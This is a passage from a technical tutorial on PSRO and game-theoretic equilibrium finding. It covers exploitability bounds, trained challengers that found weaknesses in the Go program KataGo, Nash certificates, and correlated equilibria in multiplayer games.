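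Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the two averages gives a narrower range from the same games. The error falls from 0.019 to about 0.012, provided all 200,000 games are independent. The lower limit becomes 0.038, and the upper limit becomes 0.062 plus both oracle errors.

### What Simulation-Free PSRO gives up

Filling the payoff table can take more games than training does, especially with more players. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four players, ten policies each and 1,000 games per combination. Adding the tenth policy for each player requires 3.439 million games, while training one response takes about 10,000. With two players, the same step requires 19,000 games.

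Their method plays no games just to fill the table. It keeps a limited window of policies, 30 in the main experiments, and records the scores from training games in what they call a "sketchy" payoff matrix. When the window is full, the method uses this matrix to decide which policy to remove:

1. Find an equilibrium of the matrix and set aside the policies it uses.
2. Repeat with the remaining policies until none are left.
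3. From the last group, remove the policy with the smallest probability in that group's equilibrium.

More games do not shrink α for the sketchy matrix, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes a fixed pair of policies and one of these was still learning. Suppose a response averages −0.4 against an opponent in the first half of training and 0.2 in the second half, and the final policy also earns 0.2. The recorded average is −0.1, so the entry is wrong by 0.3 however many games it includes.

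Liu and colleagues argue that a rough ranking is enough to choose a weak policy to remove, and their experiments support this. Removing policies at random gave clearly worse results in Leduc poker. Their full method's exploitability was as low as or lower than that of the PSRO methods they tested. Standard PSRO took 2.58 times as long as their method in Leduc and 1.81 times as long in two-player Goofspiel.

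They acknowledge that without an accurate table, the method can't compute the restricted equilibrium that PSRO normally returns. For the comparison, they still scored every method by the equilibrium of its final policies. So the results are good evidence about the quality of the collected policies, but a user who skips the table may end up with a more exploitable mixture of them.

Removing policies also undermines the earlier arguments that the loop must end, which assume that populations only grow. Liu and colleagues offer a convergence proof for an idealised version that uses exact responses and payoffs and removes only policies with zero probability in the current equilibrium. The proof relies on the sum of the players' payoffs never falling, but in a zero-sum game that sum is always 0, so it can't measure progress.

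Rock-paper-scissors with room for two policies per player is a counterexample. When both players have rock and paper, the equilibrium is paper and the best response is scissors, which replaces rock. The equilibrium is then scissors, so rock replaces paper. The equilibrium is then rock, so paper replaces scissors, and both players have rock and paper again.

A user can recover most of what the method gives up by building one payoff table at the end. With 30 policies per player and 3,000 games per entry, this takes 2.7 million games and gives an error of about ±0.084 if payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The table's equilibrium is a pair of fixed mixtures, so the user can train new responses to it and run the final check with two payoffs.

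## Testing the final strategy with new opponents and proving upper bounds

After a PSRO run ends, we can freeze its final mixtures and train new opponents to beat them. The opponents' gains give a lower bound on exploitability. An upper bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no strategy in the full game can earn more than a stated amount against the mixtures. Researchers have computed certificates for small poker games, but the evidence for Go programs provides only lower bounds.

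### Training a challenger with search

We will call a new opponent trained against a frozen strategy a challenger. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, train one by combining reinforcement learning with tree search. The challenger chooses each move as follows:

1. Draw a possible hidden state, such as the other player's cards. The probabilities take into account what the challenger has seen and how the frozen strategy plays.
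2. Play forward from that state, using the frozen strategy for the other player's moves. If the search stops before the game ends, a network estimates the result.
3. Repeat this many times (800 in the experiments with hidden information), then choose a move according to how often the search tried it.

The network learns from the results of the games and from the moves the search preferred.

Against a PSRO mixture, the hidden state in step 1 includes the policy drawn from the mixture at the start of the game. Suppose the mixture uses policy A 90% of the time and policy B 10% of the time, and that A bets on a tenth of its hands while B always bets. After a bet, the chance of facing B rises from 10% to 0.1/(0.09 + 0.1), or about 53%, so a challenger that still assumed 10% would choose its response using the wrong probabilities. Timbers and colleagues' method works only if a computer can list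 the possible hidden states with their probabilities.

In small games, we can compare exact exploitability with the gains that challengers find. The table shows the sum of both players' gains. Some of the frozen strategies choose moves at random, and the others were trained for 100,000 episodes with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Game | Frozen strategy | Challenger stores values in | Gain found | Exact exploitability |
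|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | random | a table | 4.72 | 4.74 |
| Leduc poker | random | a network | 4.07 | 4.74 |
| Leduc poker | A2C | a network | 4.46 | 4.78 |
| Liar's Dice | random | a table | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Liar's Dice | random | a network | 1.47 | 1.56 |
| Liar's Dice | A2C | a network | 1.53 | 1.58 |

The challengers found between 86% and 99.6% of the exact value. According to the exact values, the A2C strategies were slightly more exploitable than random play. When Timbers and colleagues instead played a near-equilibrium strategy against the A2C strategy in Leduc, it won only 30% of what a best response would have won, because it plays too safely to make a good challenger, like the near-equilibrium bot in the earlier Leduc test.

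Exact search is the better choice for games this small. It finds a best response in Leduc in about 30 microseconds, while the learned method takes 150 seconds.

The next test used no-limit Texas hold'em with four betting options, which has about 4 × 10¹³ situations. The frozen strategies were simple enough that their exploitability could be calculated by hand. Timbers and colleagues compared their method with local best response, which searches a short way ahead and uses a poker-specific rule to estimate the rest. The figures are in big blinds per game, again summed over both players.

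| Frozen strategy | Learned challenger | Local best response | Exact exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 1.61 | 2.31 | 2.33 |
| Random | 8.71 | 5.69 | 8.80 |

The learned challenger missed almost a third of the possible gain against a strategy that always calls. Local best response did very well there because its rule assumes that the other player always calls, but it missed over a third of the gain against random play. Both methods give lower bounds, so we can run both and keep the larger result, which would have been at least 98.9% of the exact value in all three cases.

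Timbers and colleagues also trained challengers against their own version of AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with tree search. In chess, the challenger beat an early version of the agent but failed against versions trained for at least twice as long. They suspect that the challenger never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. Its failure is poor evidence that the agent was hard to beat, because the agent was still weak. Without search, the agent's network couldn't beat the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish.

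In Go, the challenger learned to beat the agent however much the agent searched, but it took longer to find the weakness when the agent searched more. The weakness was that the agent passed in positions it evaluated as wins but that counted as losses under the computer rules. The large experiments ran for a day, using 64 specialised chips to play games and four to train the network.

### Designing a fair test

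PSRO's own oracle tends to miss the same counter-strategies repeatedly, so a fair test needs several challengers trained from new random weights, each with a larger budget than the oracle had. At least one challenger needs to be trained with an algorithm that the run didn't use.

*ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) trains a strategy against several candidate responses, adjusting it to lower the score of whichever candidate does best against it. In some games, one candidate stayed ahead, so the others were never trained and the method behaved as if it had only one. Martin and Sandholm fixed this by training every candidate, with more weight on the better ones. When testing a frozen strategy, we can avoid the problem by giving each challenger its own full training budget, then choosing the best one and measuring its gain in new games.

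If each response in the run was trained for 10,000 episodes, we might train challengers for 100,000 and then a million. If the gain is still rising at a million, the current figure probably understates exploitability noticeably. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the figure is accurate, for the reasons given earlier.

The amount of training needed to find a weakness is also informative. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both have the highest possible exploitability, but the first is much harder to beat. This difference may matter to a user who expects opponents with limited resources.

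A challenger that loses every game may learn nothing, as probably happened in chess. A common remedy is to train it first against an easier version of the frozen strategy, such as an earlier checkpoint or a version that searches less, and make that opponent stronger as the challenger improves. Only games against the frozen strategy itself count as the test.

We can also check whether the challenger can find known weaknesses. If the first mixtures of a PSRO run lose heavily to policies that the run added later, we can hide those policies from the challenger and train it against the early mixtures. If it gains much less than the hidden policies do, its failure to exploit the final mixtures is very weak evidence that they are hard to exploit.

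### What challengers found in KataGo

Two studies of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the first study began, show what weaknesses challengers can find in a strong agent. KataGo's developers trained its network by self-play, in which the network improves by playing against itself, rather than with PSRO. During games, KataGo combines the network with search.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained challengers that could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. During search, a challenger used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Each challenger trained first against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as its win rate rose.

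The first challenger got KataGo to pass too early, and used only 0.13% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the challenger lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a second challenger against this version, and it exploited a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo often predicted a win with over 99% confidence until just before the capture.

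| Challenger's method | Training, as a share of KataGo's | Positions KataGo searched per move | Challenger's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pass | 0.13% | none | 99.9% |
| Ring capture | 14% | none | 100% |
| Ring capture | 14% | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Ring capture | 14% | 1 million | 82% |
| Ring capture | 14% | 10 million | 72% |

The last two rows come from only 50 games each. The table covers KataGo without the extra passing rule, but the ring capture also won 95.7% of games against the version with the rule when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to play much better than the best humans.

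Wang and colleagues also report that, in a later version of Timbers and colleagues' study, the challenger won 90% of its Go games against an AlphaZero agent without search and 65% when the agent searched 800 positions per move.

A challenger's win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the challenger does equally well with both colours. If it wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo, then the pair of strategies in which both players use KataGo has an exploitability of at least 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, out of a maximum of 1. A 72% win rate gives a bound of 0.44.

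The challengers generally play badly and lose to human amateurs, so a ranking based on matches between ordinary strong programs would miss the weakness. People can exploit it too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the ring capture from game records and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

### Repeated defence against new challengers

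KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The old challenger won steadily less often, and it won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that searched 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the challenger further, using about half as much computation as before. It won 47% of games against the same version when that version searched 4,096 positions per move, again by capturing a ring.

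In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo against new challengers. One won 65% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. After the developers added positions from that challenger to KataGo's training, another won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 positions per move. Both still used ring captures. A third challenger, trained from an early checkpoint to encourage different behaviour, found a new weakness in the December network. KataGo gave away two stones and then couldn't take back the stone it needed, because the rules forbid repeating a position. This challenger won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 positions per move, and its training used 6% as much computation as KataGo's.

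Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds of defence and attack. In each round, they trained the defender until its results against the latest challenger stopped improving, then trained the challenger to beat the new defender. The defender played 18% of its training games against the challenger and the rest against itself.

With moderate search, each defender learned to win over 95% of games against the challenger it had trained with. The last defender also beat all the earlier challengers. But the ninth challenger, trained specifically against the last defender, won 42% of games even when that defender searched 65,536 positions per move. Training this challenger took 26% as much computation as training the defender.

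Next, Tseng and colleagues trained a new challenger that had never met the earlier defenders. It won 81% of games against the last defender when that defender searched 512 positions per move, using less than 5% of the defender's computation. It did worse when the defender searched more, so the defence had some effect. It also used a ring capture, but with differently shaped groups of stones.

These defenders trained mainly against themselves and one challenger, rather than against a mixture of policies as in PSRO, and this difference could affect their robustness. Wang and colleagues suggest that PSRO and similar methods, which need more computation, might be more robust than self-play, but neither study tests this. The win rates therefore don't estimate the exploitability of a PSRO strategy.

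The experiment still shows how misleading results against known opponents can be. If we had put the defenders and the first eight challengers into a payoff table, the last defender would have looked almost unbeatable. A restricted equilibrium over those policies would not have revealed the weakness that the ninth challenger exploited.

The challengers from rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly against their own defenders, which made those defenders look robust. But the ninth challenger could beat all three defenders. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the weaker challengers had got stuck in local optima during training, and that these three defenders were no safer than the others. In a PSRO run with the same kind of oracle, a low measured gain in round five could have ended the loop.

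Changing the network's design didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program still lost to ring captures. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because training only against similar opponents does little to encourage exploration of such positions.

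### How a certificate works

In *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2020) show how to prove an upper bound without exploring the whole game. They explore part of the game tree and put a lower and an upper limit on the payoff of every unexplored branch. The limits have to be correct but can be loose. In Goofspiel, for example, the prizes that nobody has won yet limit how much the score can still change.

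Let u⁻ be the payoff to row if every unexplored branch gives row its lower limit, and u⁺ the payoff if every unexplored branch gives row its upper limit. The true payoff u lies between them, whatever the players do in those branches. For any pair of strategies (x, y), therefore,

exploitability ≤ max u⁺(i, y) − min u⁻(x, j).

This is the formula for exploitability with the true payoffs replaced by their limits. The right-hand side depends only on the explored part of the tree, and its calculation time is proportional to that part's size. The explored tree, its payoff limits and the strategies together form the certificate. The bound doesn't use any trained response, so it contains no unknown oracle error.

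We can also choose the strategies that minimize the bound. Row plays a strategy x that is optimal in the game with payoffs u⁻, which is optimistic for column. Column plays a strategy y that is optimal in the game with payoffs u⁺, which is optimistic for row. If these games have values v⁻ and v⁺, then in the full game x secures at least v⁻ for row and y limits row to at most v⁺. Exploitability is therefore at most v⁺ − v⁻.

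Suppose row chooses A or B, and column chooses a or b without seeing row's choice. Two of the four combinations end the game. The other two lead to further play that we haven't explored:

| | Column a | Column b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row A** | 1.5 to 2.5 | 4 |
| **Row B** | 1 | 0 to 10 |

With the lower limits, row can guarantee 1.5 by playing A, and column can hold row to 1.5 by playing a, so v⁻ = 1.5. With the upper limits, column can hold row to 2.5 by playing a, and row can earn that much by playing A, so v⁺ = 2.5. Exploitability is therefore at most 1.

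To improve the bound, Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm explores the branches that the players would reach if each used its strategy from the game that is optimistic for that player. Here row would play A and column would play a. If the payoff of that branch turns out to be 2, both games have the value 2, so exploitability is 0 and the algorithm stops. It never has to explore the branch after B and b, however large it is, because column can avoid that branch by playing a.

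In the earlier three-strategy game, both oracles could miss strategy 3 and report gains of 0 while exploitability was 4. Suppose the payoffs involving strategy 3 are unexplored, and we know only that all payoffs lie between −2 and 2. When both players use strategy 2, the certificate formula gives 2 − (−2) = 4. This is the largest possible bound, but unlike the measured gains, it correctly shows that we haven't proved the strategies are in equilibrium.

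### Limits on a trained response's error

Payoff limits can also supply the limit on oracle error that the two-sided bound requires. If row's oracle returns r against y, then

oracle error ≤ max u⁺(i, y) − u(r, y).

Suppose the branch after A and a is worth 2, and the column player's mixture plays a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2. The row player's oracle returns A, which earns 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4. Strategy B could earn at most 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. The oracle error is therefore at most 0.4, even though we know only the limits on the value of the branch after B and b.

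Double oracle for game trees also works with part of a tree. As Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský (2018) describe it in *Constructing Imperfect Recall Abstractions to Solve Large Extensive-Form Games*, the players start with only some of their actions, and the algorithm adds more until it has the desired approximation of an equilibrium. Its best responses search the full game, whereas a certificate uses only the explored part. If a full search would take too much computation, we can stop it early and assign the upper limit on payoffs to every leaf it hasn't expanded. This gives an upper limit on the best response's payoff, which we can lower by expanding more leaves.

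### How large certificates are

A certificate for a deterministic strategy must cover everything the other player might do, but it doesn't need to cover moves that the strategy never makes. For example, a game without hidden information or chance, in which the players alternate for 40 moves with two options each time, has about 1.1 trillion possible courses of play. Fixing one player's strategy leaves only 2²⁰, or about a million. About two million courses are therefore enough to check both players' strategies, although finding the right strategies may take longer.

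A certificate for such a game generally needs roughly the square root of the number of courses of play. Hidden information can make certificates much larger. Zhang and Sandholm give an example with repeated rounds of matching pennies, where only one player learns the results during play. A certificate for a small ε needs almost the whole game tree in this example.

The results were more encouraging in Leduc poker with larger decks and no limit on the number of raises. The table gives the size of the explored part of the game in each certificate and, for comparison, the size of the full game with at most 12 raises in a row. Every certificate proves an exploitability of exactly 0.

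| Card ranks | Positions in the game | Positions explored | Positions needed after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 197,736 | 13.3% | 6.5% |
| 9 | 1,181,512 | 11.7% | 4.4% |
| 13 | 3,578,472 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

The game tree is infinite because players can keep raising forever. The algorithm solved the game by exploring only a finite part of the tree, with no more than 12 raises in a row.

These percentages are still far too high for the games in which people need PSRO most. Timbers and colleagues estimate that unrestricted no-limit Texas hold'em has roughly 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, and a billionth of that is still 10¹⁵¹. Go has no hidden information, but the square root of its roughly 10¹⁷⁰ positions is still 10⁸⁵. Zhang and Sandholm also prove that an algorithm that can learn the rules only by exploring can need time exponential in the size of the smallest certificate to find one, because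 the useful branch may be the last one it tries.

Neural policies make the problem harder because they usually give every legal move some probability. Suppose column's strategy leaves the explored part with probability 1% at each of 50 decisions. It then leaves in about 39% of games, which can raise the bound by as much as 0.39 times the payoff range. One remedy is to set small probabilities to zero and rescale the rest before calculating the certificate. The guarantee then applies only to the changed strategy, so the user has to play that one.

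### Certificates from complete games

The first certificate method requires that we can jump to any point in the game tree and that we know the probabilities of chance events such as card deals. Many simulators only let us play from the beginning and see what happens. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) extends the method to these simulators.

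After each game, they add the new positions to the explored tree and update the estimated probabilities of chance events. To allow for sampling error, they lower u⁻ and raise u⁺ at each chance event by ρ times the payoff range that remains after it. If an event has k possible outcomes and we have observed it m times in t games, then

ρ = √((k ln 2 + ln(2Ct²)) / 2m)

in a two-player game, where C is the number of chance events in the explored tree. All the limits are then correct with probability at least 1 − 2/t².

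Suppose each game begins with a draw of one of six cards, there are no other chance events, and the payoff range is 2. After 10,000 games, ρ is about 0.034. Each limit moves by 0.068, which adds 0.14 to the bound on exploitability. After a million games, the extra term is about 0.016. If we know that every card is equally likely, as we usually do in a card game, we can leave the term out.

During exploration, each player's strategy again comes from the game that is optimistic for that player, so the algorithm samples branches that could still change the answer. One version solves both games exactly with a linear program. A faster version updates the strategies slightly after each game played, using a regret-minimising method similar to those in online double oracle.

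Zhang and Sandholm tested these algorithms on four-card Goofspiel, whose game tree has 54,421 positions, and on 13-rank Leduc with a limit on raises, whose tree has 166,366. In both, the algorithms proved a bound below the payoff range (20 in Goofspiel and 26 in Leduc) after fewer games than the tree has positions. A much smaller bound may require many more games, since the sampling term shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of games.

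### Proving optimality from a payoff limit

In some games, a limit that follows directly from the rules is enough. In the capture-the-flag game of Frost and colleagues, as we saw earlier, the defence can't improve on 0 captures, however weak its trained oracle is. We can write this as a certificate. The attackers are the row player, and their oracle finds max u(i, y) against the defence's mixture y by comparing all three heuristics. With 0 as the lower limit for everything the defence's oracle hasn't tried, the bound is

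exploitability ≤ max u(i, y) − 0.

If none of the three heuristics scores against y, exploitability is 0 and y is optimal. On a street map with 200 vertices, one run started with 2 captures per game, the maximum for its two attackers, and ended with 0.

The proof requires the comparison to include every heuristic in the attackers' library. In the same run, the restricted value fell to 0 in the second and fourth rounds, but rose each time because the attackers added a heuristic that could score. A value of 0 in the restricted game is therefore not proof until the attackers' oracle has checked the rest of the library.

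The proof also assumes the estimated payoffs are accurate. Frost and colleagues estimated each payoff from 20 simulated games during the runs. In the randomised trials, they used 100 games to check the choices of views that appeared in the final mixtures. If a choice of views concedes no captures in 20 independent games against each of the three heuristics, then with 95% confidence each heuristic's chance of scoring in a game is at most about 19%. With two attackers, the average could still be as high as 0.37 captures per game. After 100 such games against each heuristic, that upper limit on the average falls to about 0.08. Frost and colleagues used few games because their heuristics behave almost deterministically, with random choices only to break ties. With no randomness, one game against each heuristic would be enough.

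The larger assumption is that the attackers will only use those three heuristics. In the 200-vertex run, each new heuristic became the attackers' most used one as soon as it entered their population. Frost and colleagues suggest that the defence was adapting closely to the attackers it had already met, which they call a critical limitation. A fourth heuristic could therefore score against a defence that is provably optimal against the first three. A user could look for one by freezing the defence and training a challenger that controls the attackers' individual moves. Any captures it made would show how much the defence can concede to strategies outside the original three.

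## Games with more than two players or without opposed interests

The bound on a single player's true gain holds for any number of players, whether or not their interests conflict. But outside two-player zero-sum games, an approximate equilibrium is less useful because each player's strategy may do well only if the others play their parts of the same equilibrium. Even the restricted game can be hard to solve there.

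### One player's deviation at a time

Suppose n players each use a mixture over their population. If we hold the other players' mixtures fixed, player p faces the same single-agent problem as before. Its oracle returns a response with measured gain g_p, and if the oracle error is at most ε_p, then

g_p ≤ player p's true gain ≤ g_p + ε_p.

The bound on a player's gain from deviating doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs, so it holds whether or not their interests are opposed. If the loop stops once every measured gain is at most δ, and no oracle error exceeds ε, the final mixtures are a (δ + ε)-equilibrium.

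Adding up the inequalities bounds NashConv, the sum of all the players' true gains. If four players each have a measured gain of 0.02 and an oracle error of at most 0.05, NashConv lies between 0.08 and 0.28.

The argument that the loop must end also carries over, since it compares each new response only with the same player's earlier policies.

The final check takes more games than it does in a two-player zero-sum game. There, the payoffs of the current mixtures cancel when we add the players' gains, so two measured payoffs are enough. In general, we need one set of games for each player's response and another for the current mixtures. With three players, that means four sets of games and six average payoffs. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and each set has 100,000 games, Hoeffding's inequality puts all six averages within about 0.0105 of their true values at 95% confidence, so each gain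 is accurate to within 0.021.

### Equilibria from separate runs

The next example is based on one that Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021) use in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*. Two drivers meet at a junction, and each can go or wait. The entries are row's payoff followed by column's:

| | Column goes | Column waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Row goes** | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
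| **Row waits** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose we run PSRO with exact oracles and both players start with a policy that waits. Going is the best response to waiting, so after one round both populations contain both actions. The restricted game is now the full game, which has three equilibria. In two of them, one player goes and the other waits, and in the third, each player goes with probability 1/11.

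The solver may return any of them. Suppose the first run ends with row going and column waiting, and the second ends with row waiting and column going. In both runs every true gain is 0. We then combine strategies from the two runs:

| Row's strategy from | Column's strategy from | Payoffs | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| run 1 | run 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| run 2 | run 2 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| run 1 | run 2 | −10, −10 | 20 |
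| run 2 | run 1 | 0, 0 | 2 |

In the third row both drivers go and crash, although each is using its part of an exact equilibrium.

This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose two runs produce pairs (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) with exploitability E₁ and E₂. Then x₁ guarantees the row player at least v − E₁, and y₂ limits the row player to at most v + E₂, so the exploitability of (x₁, y₂) is at most E₁ + E₂. The proof relies on every equilibrium having the same value v, but the equilibria of the junction game give the row player payoffs of 1, 0 and 0. For the same reason, the junction game has no counterpart to the bracket around the value of the game.

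With more than two players, the guarantee can fail even if their interests are opposed. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If one player differs from the other two, that player pays each of them 1 point. If all three match, nobody pays. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose by a fair coin flip, and each player then earns 0 on average. But if two players secretly agree on the same side while the third still chooses at random, the third differs from them half the time and loses 1 point per game on average. No strategy guarantees the third player an average above −1, so reporting an equilibrium payoff of 0 doesn't show that any player can secure it.

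Marris and colleagues conclude that in these games an equilibrium isn't enough to determine what an individual player should do, because a player can't control which equilibrium the others choose. A low NashConv also doesn't guarantee high payoffs. In their Trade Comm test, two players privately receive items, exchange one signal each and propose trades, and both score 1 if the trades are compatible. A new signal helps only if the other player understands it, so it may be that neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. The usual PSRO rules for choosing mixtures performed poorly in this game even with exact best responses.

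### Solving the restricted game

In the two-player zero-sum case, a linear program solves the restricted game exactly. Without opposed interests, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but computer scientists generally doubt that a polynomial-time algorithm can find one for the PPAD-complete problems, which are the hardest in the class. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that finding an ε-equilibrium is also PPAD-complete if ε shrinks as one over a polynomial in the number of strategies.

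Computing a Nash equilibrium can remain hard even when a fixed error ε is allowed. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) proves that, for some constant ε, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium in two-player games with k strategies per player requires roughly k^(log k) time, under an assumption about how hard PPAD problems are. For games with many players, *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) shows that the problem is still PPAD-complete for a constant ε, even when each player has only two actions and interacts directly with at most three others.

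These are worst-case results, and a PSRO population is usually small. As in the two-player case, the final bound doesn't require an exact restricted equilibrium. The payoff table shows, apart from sampling error, how much a player can gain by switching to a policy it already has, so we should take the larger of that gain and the oracle's gain as the measured gain.

An inaccurate solver can, however, keep the loop from ending. If each player can still gain up to ζ within its own population, a response with a measured gain above δ differs in payoff from every earlier policy by more than δ − ζ. When ζ is smaller than δ, the loop still ends by the earlier argument. Otherwise, the oracle may keep returning policies already in the population.

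### Multiple oracles for continuous games

Kroupa and Votroubek extended double oracle to any number of players in *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games*. Each player chooses from a compact set, such as the numbers from −1 to 1, and payoffs are continuous. The algorithm runs double oracle with one oracle per player and stops when no player's response gains more than a threshold, again called δ. The result is a δ-equilibrium if the responses are exact and, by the bound above, a (δ + ε)-equilibrium if their errors are at most ε.

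Their main theorem is that the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds for any δ above zero. With δ = 0, it may run forever and the sequence of restricted equilibria may not converge, but the limit of any convergent subsequence is an exact equilibrium. The theorem assumes that every oracle solves its problem "to global optimality".

One of their test games shows how much depends on this assumption. Player 1 picks x and player 2 picks y, both between −1 and 1, and their payoffs are

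u₁ = −3x²y² − 2x³ + 3y³ + 2xy − x,

u₂ = 2x²y² + x²y − 4y³ − x² + 4y.

Kroupa and Votroubek used a global optimiser for polynomials as the oracle and found an equilibrium in which player 1 plays 0.11 with probability 44% and −1 with probability 56%, while player 2 plays 0.72. The payoffs are 1.13 and 1.81.

Now suppose player 1's oracle uses gradient ascent with small steps and always starts at x = 0. The loop can then stop at x ≈ 0.065 and y ≈ 0.578. Against this y, player 1's payoff has a local maximum at x ≈ 0.065 and a local minimum at x ≈ −0.40, and it rises again as x approaches −1. The oracle stays at the local maximum and finds no gain. Player 2's response is globally optimal, so its gain is also 0. But player 1 could raise its payoff from 0.59 to 1.42 by choosing x = −1, a true gain of 0.83.

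Kroupa and Votroubek used local solvers for some other games and report that the solvers performed well enough. In one of these games, each player picks an angle and receives a payoff that is a sum of cosine waves of the same frequency. Such a sum is itself a single cosine wave with only one peak, so a local search can't get stuck at a lower peak. The local solver's success in this game is therefore little evidence about neural networks.

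The experimenters also had trouble solving the restricted games. On large games without opposed interests, the solvers in the game-theory library Gambit sometimes returned nothing or never finished, so the experimenters had to switch to an approximate method. Restricted games are much easier if they consist of separate games between pairs of players and all payoffs add up to zero, because a linear program can solve them. For randomly generated five-player games with this structure and polynomial payoffs, the algorithm reached a 0.01-equilibrium in about five rounds on average.

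### Correlated equilibria

Another way to avoid the hard restricted problem is to look for a different kind of equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws one policy for each player from a joint distribution that everyone knows, and privately recommends it to that player. No player can gain by disobeying after hearing its recommendation.

At the junction, the mediator can be a traffic light that tells one driver, chosen with equal probability, to go and the other to wait. A driver told to go knows that the other will wait, so obeying earns 1 and waiting would earn 0. A driver told to wait earns 0, and going would cause a crash. Each driver earns 0.5 on average, compared with 0 in the equilibrium where both drivers randomise independently.

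A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by committing to a policy of its own before hearing its recommendation. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. A linear program can find either kind of correlated equilibrium from the payoff table, but the table grows quickly with the number of players. With four players and 20 policies each, it has 160,000 combinations of policies.

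The mediator has to be present when the policies are used. Without one, if each driver independently goes with probability 1/2, they crash a quarter of the time and each earns −2.25 on average. The players also have to agree on which joint distribution the mediator uses.

In a two-player zero-sum game, removing the mediator does not increase the players' total gain from deviating. Let w be row's average payoff with the mediator, and let x and y be the marginal distributions of row's and column's strategies. If row can gain at most a by ignoring the mediator and column at most b, then max_i u(i, y) ≤ w + a and min_j u(x, j) ≥ w − b. The exploitability of (x, y) is therefore at most a + b.

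### Joint PSRO

Marris and colleagues use these equilibria in Joint PSRO. The solver returns a joint distribution over the populations instead of a separate mixture for each player, and there are two versions of the oracle:

- **For a coarse correlated equilibrium**, each player trains one response per round. At the start of each episode, we draw a joint recommendation, discard the player's own part and let the other players follow theirs.
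- **For a correlated equilibrium**, each player trains one response for every policy the mediator might recommend to it. When training the response to a particular recommendation, we use only the draws in which the player receives it.

In both cases, the other players' policies have to come from the same draw, because they may be correlated with one another.

The second version can require a lot of computation. If each policy in a population leads to one new response, the population can double every round, growing from one policy to 1,024 in ten rounds. In their experiments, Marris and colleagues added only the response with the largest gain for each player. However, measuring how close the distribution is to a correlated equilibrium still requires computing all the responses.

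The convergence proof follows the one for double oracle. It assumes that the full game has finitely many deterministic policies, that every best response is exact, and that the solver finds an exact equilibrium of the restricted game. Marris and colleagues also used exact responses and payoffs in their experiments and left reinforcement learning to later work.

They also prove convergence when the loop updates only some players in each round, provided that the solver returns the same distribution as long as the populations don't change. Their counterexample shows why this condition matters. Suppose a restricted game has two coarse correlated equilibria. Only player 2 can improve on the first, and only player 1 can improve on the second. If the solver returns the first whenever player 1 trains and the second whenever player 2 trains, neither oracle finds a gain, so the loop adds no policies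 even though neither distribution is an equilibrium of the full game. The loop should therefore test every player against the same joint distribution before it stops.

Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, store all of a player's policies in one network to make training more efficient. Training a new policy can then change the old ones, which adds another source of error. Their method keeps a frozen copy of the network during each round, trains responses against it, and returns that copy if no response gains more than the threshold. The convergence theorem assumes that the network reproduces each new response exactly and preserves the old policies exactly. It also relies on Joint PSRO's proof, which assumes exact best responses. The researchers checked convergence with exact solvers in small games, but this isn't feasible for the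 robot-control and capture-the-flag tasks they also studied.

### Oracle errors under a mediator

For a coarse correlated equilibrium, player p's true gain from ignoring the mediator is again at most g_p + ε_p, where g_p is the response's payoff minus what the player earns by obeying, and ε_p is the oracle error.

This gain can be negative even with a perfect oracle, because a player who ignores the mediator loses the benefit of coordination. At the traffic light, obeying earns 0.5, always waiting earns 0 and always going earns −4.5, so the best response is always waiting, with a gain of −0.5. If we measured this gain with an oracle whose error was at most 0.3, we could conclude that the true gain was at most −0.2 and that the player had no reason to ignore the mediator.

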